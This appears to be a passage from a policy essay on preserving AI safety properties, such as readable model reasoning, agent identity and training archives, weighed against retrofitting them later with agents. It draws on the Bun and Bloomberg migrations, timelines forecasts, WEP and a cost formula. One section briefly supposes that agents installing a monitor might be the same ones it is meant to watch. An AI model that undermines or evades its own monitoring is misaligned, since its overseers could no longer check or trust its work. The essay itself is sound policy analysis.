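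Courts could also put pressure on companies that never signed anything. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that developers should not make models more capable by making them less scrutable. One way to act on this would be to borrow from the law of evidence. When a party to a lawsuit destroys documents it should have kept, a court may assume that the documents would have hurt its case. A court or legislature could treat a developer similarly if it chose a design that left no readable record of why its agent caused harm. Every developer that victims could sue would then have a financial reason to keep its models' reasoning readable. The rule would be hard to apply where the record was thin only because the model was capable enough to act without writing out its reasoning, and it would apply only after somebody had been harmed.

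## Will AI make conventions cheaper to change?

Developers who keep a model's reasoning readable give something up now to avoid a loss later. That isn't worthwhile if they could quickly restore whatever was missing once they needed it. People who doubt that lock-out is a serious problem can point out that agents now do in days some of the work that used to take programmers a year, and that developers replace their models every few months. A company can also drop an old feature quickly when it controls the service. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, on 30 October 2026 the company gave customers one month to stop using a faster mode of Claude Opus 4.8.

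### What AI agents have already rewritten

Bun, which Anthropic owns, is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, with about 22 million downloads a month. Its developers wrote it in Zig, which leaves much of the memory management to the programmer, and they kept having to fix memory bugs. Bun (2026) says the choice of language was until very recently "a one-way decision" for a project like this. Willison (2026) quotes a similar remark, that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN".

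In May 2026 one engineer used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun into Rust. Gergely, who is outside the company, describes the process in *The Pulse*. The engineer spent three hours working out translation rules with the model and tried them on three of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 agents then worked at once on 535,496 lines of code, and two more agents checked each change for mistakes. The first result didn't compile, so the agents had to work through about 16,000 errors before starting on the tests.

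After 11 days, the new version passed every test. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, while Bun estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. The rewrite introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. One came from a line of code that did necessary work inside a kind of check that Rust leaves out of the finished program, so the work was left out too.

The 11 days don't include getting the code ready for release. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, the sceptical programmer Lockwood (2026) found no release by 27 July and counted 2,475 open code changes from Bun's bot, up from 1,277 on 9 July. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) dates the stable release to 20 August, fourteen weeks after the agents finished. That is still much less than a year, and Anthropic's coding tool had been running on the new version since June.

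Bun's roughly 60,000 tests were an unusually good way to check the work. Gergely thinks a rewrite like this needs a very strong test suite and an engineer who knows the code well. Without such tests, checking can take much longer than writing. Claude wrote the first version of the main part of Anthropic's API in Rust in about a week, but TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that making it ready for customers took months. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains that users of a live service often rely on quirks that no test covers. Anthropic's engineers therefore checked the new version against the old one, and teams of agents tracked down the differences.

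That method is less useful for a safety retrofit, because the new system is supposed to behave differently. If a server starts rejecting agents that don't identify themselves, comparing it with the old server will turn up thousands of differences, and somebody has to decide which ones are intended.

Large rewrites are becoming common. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists recent ones at Shopify, X, Discord and GitHub. The GitHub rewrite involved about 800,000 lines. In each case, a single company could decide to go ahead.

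### When other people have to accept the change

Agents can write a change much faster than other people will adopt it. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (2025) describes 39 migrations that replaced 32-bit ID numbers with 64-bit ones. Three developers did them over twelve months and estimated that AI had halved the time they needed. They still wrote about a quarter of the 595 code changes by hand, and 306 people in 149 teams had to review the changes. The two largest migrations also needed a slow, careful launch, which the AI system didn't help with.

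Bloomberg, the financial data company, had more trouble. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two migrations covering about 8,600 code repositories. The AI system proposed 2,333 changes, and the teams that owned the code could accept or reject each one. At least two months later, they had accepted 729, rejected 229, and made no decision on the other 1,375 (59%).

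Running the AI cost very little compared with the engineers' time. But the owners still had to review, test and deploy each change, and take the blame if it broke something. They accepted 34% of the changes to C++ projects, which the system had compiled and tested in advance. For Python projects, where many faults appear only after deployment, they accepted 11%. These figures understate the benefit somewhat, because owners who rejected a change in 51 Python repositories later did the migration themselves in 34 of them, and in 14 of those 34 they reused most of the AI's work.

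Neither migration had a deadline, and Corchero and colleagues say that Bloomberg does complete urgent migrations. But most of these teams left the changes unapplied, even though all the teams worked for the same employer. Thousands of separate companies would probably be slower unless somebody could set them a deadline.

Cheaper labour does help when a change costs each company more than the company gains. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies, each would pay $10,000 to switch to a safer protocol and would gain only $4,000 itself. Suppose half of the $10,000 is programming and half is review, testing and disruption. If AI made the programming 90% cheaper, switching would still cost $5,500, and no company would switch. If AI also halved the other costs, the total would be $3,000, and every company would switch without a law or a subsidy.

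AI helps less with changing a convention when the first company to switch gains nothing until others follow. Agents could make it easy to run the old and new versions side by side, a burden that discouraged networks from adopting IPv6. But attackers could keep using the old, weaker version while both are running.

AI also makes it easier to build on a convention. Traffic on Anthropic's API grew roughly 1,800-fold between early 2024 and autumn 2026, doubling about every three months. If agents write new software for a protocol as fast as they can update the old software, waiting a year to change the protocol could leave more software to update.

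### How much time there may be

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks there may be little time for any retrofit. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers choose to slow down substantially. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

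Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, largely because of AI. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would have so large an effect by November. Their forecast has changed so much in three months that it could easily change again. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

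If it is right, the twelve months' notice that MCP normally gives before removing a feature would use up most of the time available, and a change that took as long as the web's move to encryption would come years too late. More capable AI would speed up the programming, but notice periods and court cases would get shorter only if people agreed to shorten them.

Trust is also a problem, because by then the agents adding a monitor to a system might be the same ones it is meant to watch. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. A developer that planned to leave its safety retrofits to such a system would need an independent check on the work, a check that is easier to build while people can still follow what the agents are doing.

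### The danger of choosing a safeguard too early

Short timelines seem to favour fixing conventions now, but people may fix the wrong thing. DRZE's ethics reference entry *Collingridge dilemma* traces this problem to David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

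CFCs are an example. Chemists introduced them around 1930 as a safer alternative to refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. In 1974 researchers warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, but by then they were in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world.

Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, observe that writers cite Collingridge's work far more than they engage with it. In his book, Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct and to look actively for signs that they were mistaken, rather than try harder to predict the future.

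WEP, the security system in the original 1997 Wi-Fi standard, shows what can happen otherwise. For each packet of data, WEP combined the network's secret key with a 24-bit number, then encrypted the packet with the result. Repeating a number could reveal information about both packets, and 24 bits allow only 16.8 million numbers. If a device chose them at random, it would have an even chance of repeating one after about 4,800 packets, which a busy network can send within seconds. In 2001 cryptographers published a worse flaw that let an eavesdropper work out the key.

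By then, manufacturers had built WEP into many devices. The first replacement, in 2003, kept the same cipher so it could run on old hardware. In 2005 thieves broke into the American retailer TJX, reportedly through a shop that still used WEP, and went on to steal at least 45.7 million card numbers. The payment card industry let shops keep using WEP until June 2010, nine years after researchers broke it.

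WEP's designers were right that Wi-Fi needed encryption, but they chose a method before enough cryptographers had examined it and gave users no easy way to replace it. An AI safeguard could go wrong in the same way. Sharif's identity scheme for agents relied on a handshake that MCP's maintainers removed in July 2026. If the scheme had been compulsory by then, the maintainers would have had to keep the handshake or redesign the scheme first. A law against ever rewarding a model for its written reasoning could be a similar mistake, because it would rule out Bakker and Anwar's method.

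### When a property is worth preserving

Whether to preserve a property now depends on what it would cost to go without it. A developer that doesn't preserve it may never need it. If it does need it, it can attempt a retrofit, which may or may not succeed in time. Preserving the property is therefore worthwhile if

k < p × [q × R + (1 − q) × L]

Here *k* is the cost of preserving it now, *p* is the chance that someone will need it, *q* is the chance that a retrofit succeeds in time, *R* is the cost of a successful retrofit, and *L* is the loss if the retrofit fails.

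Suppose *p* is 0.3, *q* is 0.5, *R* is 10 and *L* is 100. The limit is 0.3 × (5 + 50) = 16.5, so the developer should preserve the property if that costs less than 16.5. These numbers are invented, but changing them shows which effects of AI would matter most:

| Situation | q | R | Most it is worth paying now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 10 | 16.5 |
| AI makes the retrofit ten times cheaper | 0.5 | 1 | 15.2 |
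| The retrofit costs the same but nearly always works in time | 0.95 | 10 | 4.4 |
| Both improve | 0.95 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Nobody can restore the property | 0 | – | 30 |

Making the retrofit ten times cheaper barely changes the case for acting early, because most of the expected cost comes from the chance that the retrofit fails. AI weakens that case mainly if it makes retrofits more likely to succeed in time. The Bun rewrite suggests that AI can do this when one company controls the code. The Bloomberg results suggest a much smaller improvement when other people have to agree. If a log or training archive has been deleted, the chance of success, *q*, is zero however good the AI is.

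The loss, *L*, is probably the least certain input, since it could be anything from a few extra hours of work for an investigator to a catastrophe. If it were 1,000 instead of 100, the first limit would rise from 16.5 to about 152. The chance of needing the property, *p*, is also mostly a guess, because there are few past cases. Past retrofits give some idea of *q*, though the famous ones are mostly successes. The cost of preserving something now is usually the easiest to estimate, especially if it only means storing data.

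The formula also assumes that the property the developer preserves will turn out to be the useful one. If the chance of that is only one in four, the limit of 16.5 falls to about 4. A compulsory safeguard should have to pass an even stricter test, because *k* would then include the expected cost of removing it if it turned out like WEP.

Finally, whoever decides may not bear the whole loss. A developer that would suffer only a tenth of *L* would pay at most 3 to preserve the property, even though preserving it would be worth up to 16.5 to society. A self-interested developer would therefore drop the property if preserving it cost between 3 and 16.5, which is a reason for regulation even if everyone agrees on the numbers.

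### Keeping a choice open

When nobody yet knows what will work, safety measures that make it possible to adopt a solution later are usually better than those that commit everyone to a particular one.

| Keeps the choice open | Settles the choice |
|---|---|
| A version label on every model response | One permanent format for all responses |
| A tested extension point that could carry several kinds of agent ID | One compulsory ID scheme in the core of the protocol |
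| A sealed archive of training data | A rule that investigators must use a particular attribution tool |
| A cap on opaque serial depth that expires after two years | A permanent ban on looped models |

Experience with TLS showed that version numbers and extension points work only if the software receiving them can handle new values. The designers of an agent protocol could copy GREASE from the start by having clients regularly send made-up identity types that servers must ignore. This would cause very little disruption while there are still few faulty servers to break.

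Keeping records creates privacy risks, but it leaves more options open than any of the other measures, because investigators can later study the records with methods that nobody has invented yet.

If something has an expiry date, people don't have to find and replace every old copy of it. Since March 2026, new certificates for public websites have been limited to 200 days, so if browser makers change the rules for new certificates, every site that stays online will be following them within about seven months. Credentials for AI agents could expire too, so that a flawed scheme would disappear as its credentials ran out.

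An expiry date is riskier on a law, because legislators busy with other matters could let a good safeguard lapse. A legislature could reduce that risk by making the general duty permanent and letting only the technical details expire. For example, it could permanently require developers to keep their models monitorable but have a regulator review the tests and the passing score every two years. If the regulator missed a review, the old score would stay in force.

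These measures also have limits. An optional ID field doesn't help when operators leave it blank, so someone may eventually have to choose a scheme and enforce it. Each extension point also adds code that can contain bugs. A developer can keep the choice open for model weights only by waiting to publish them.
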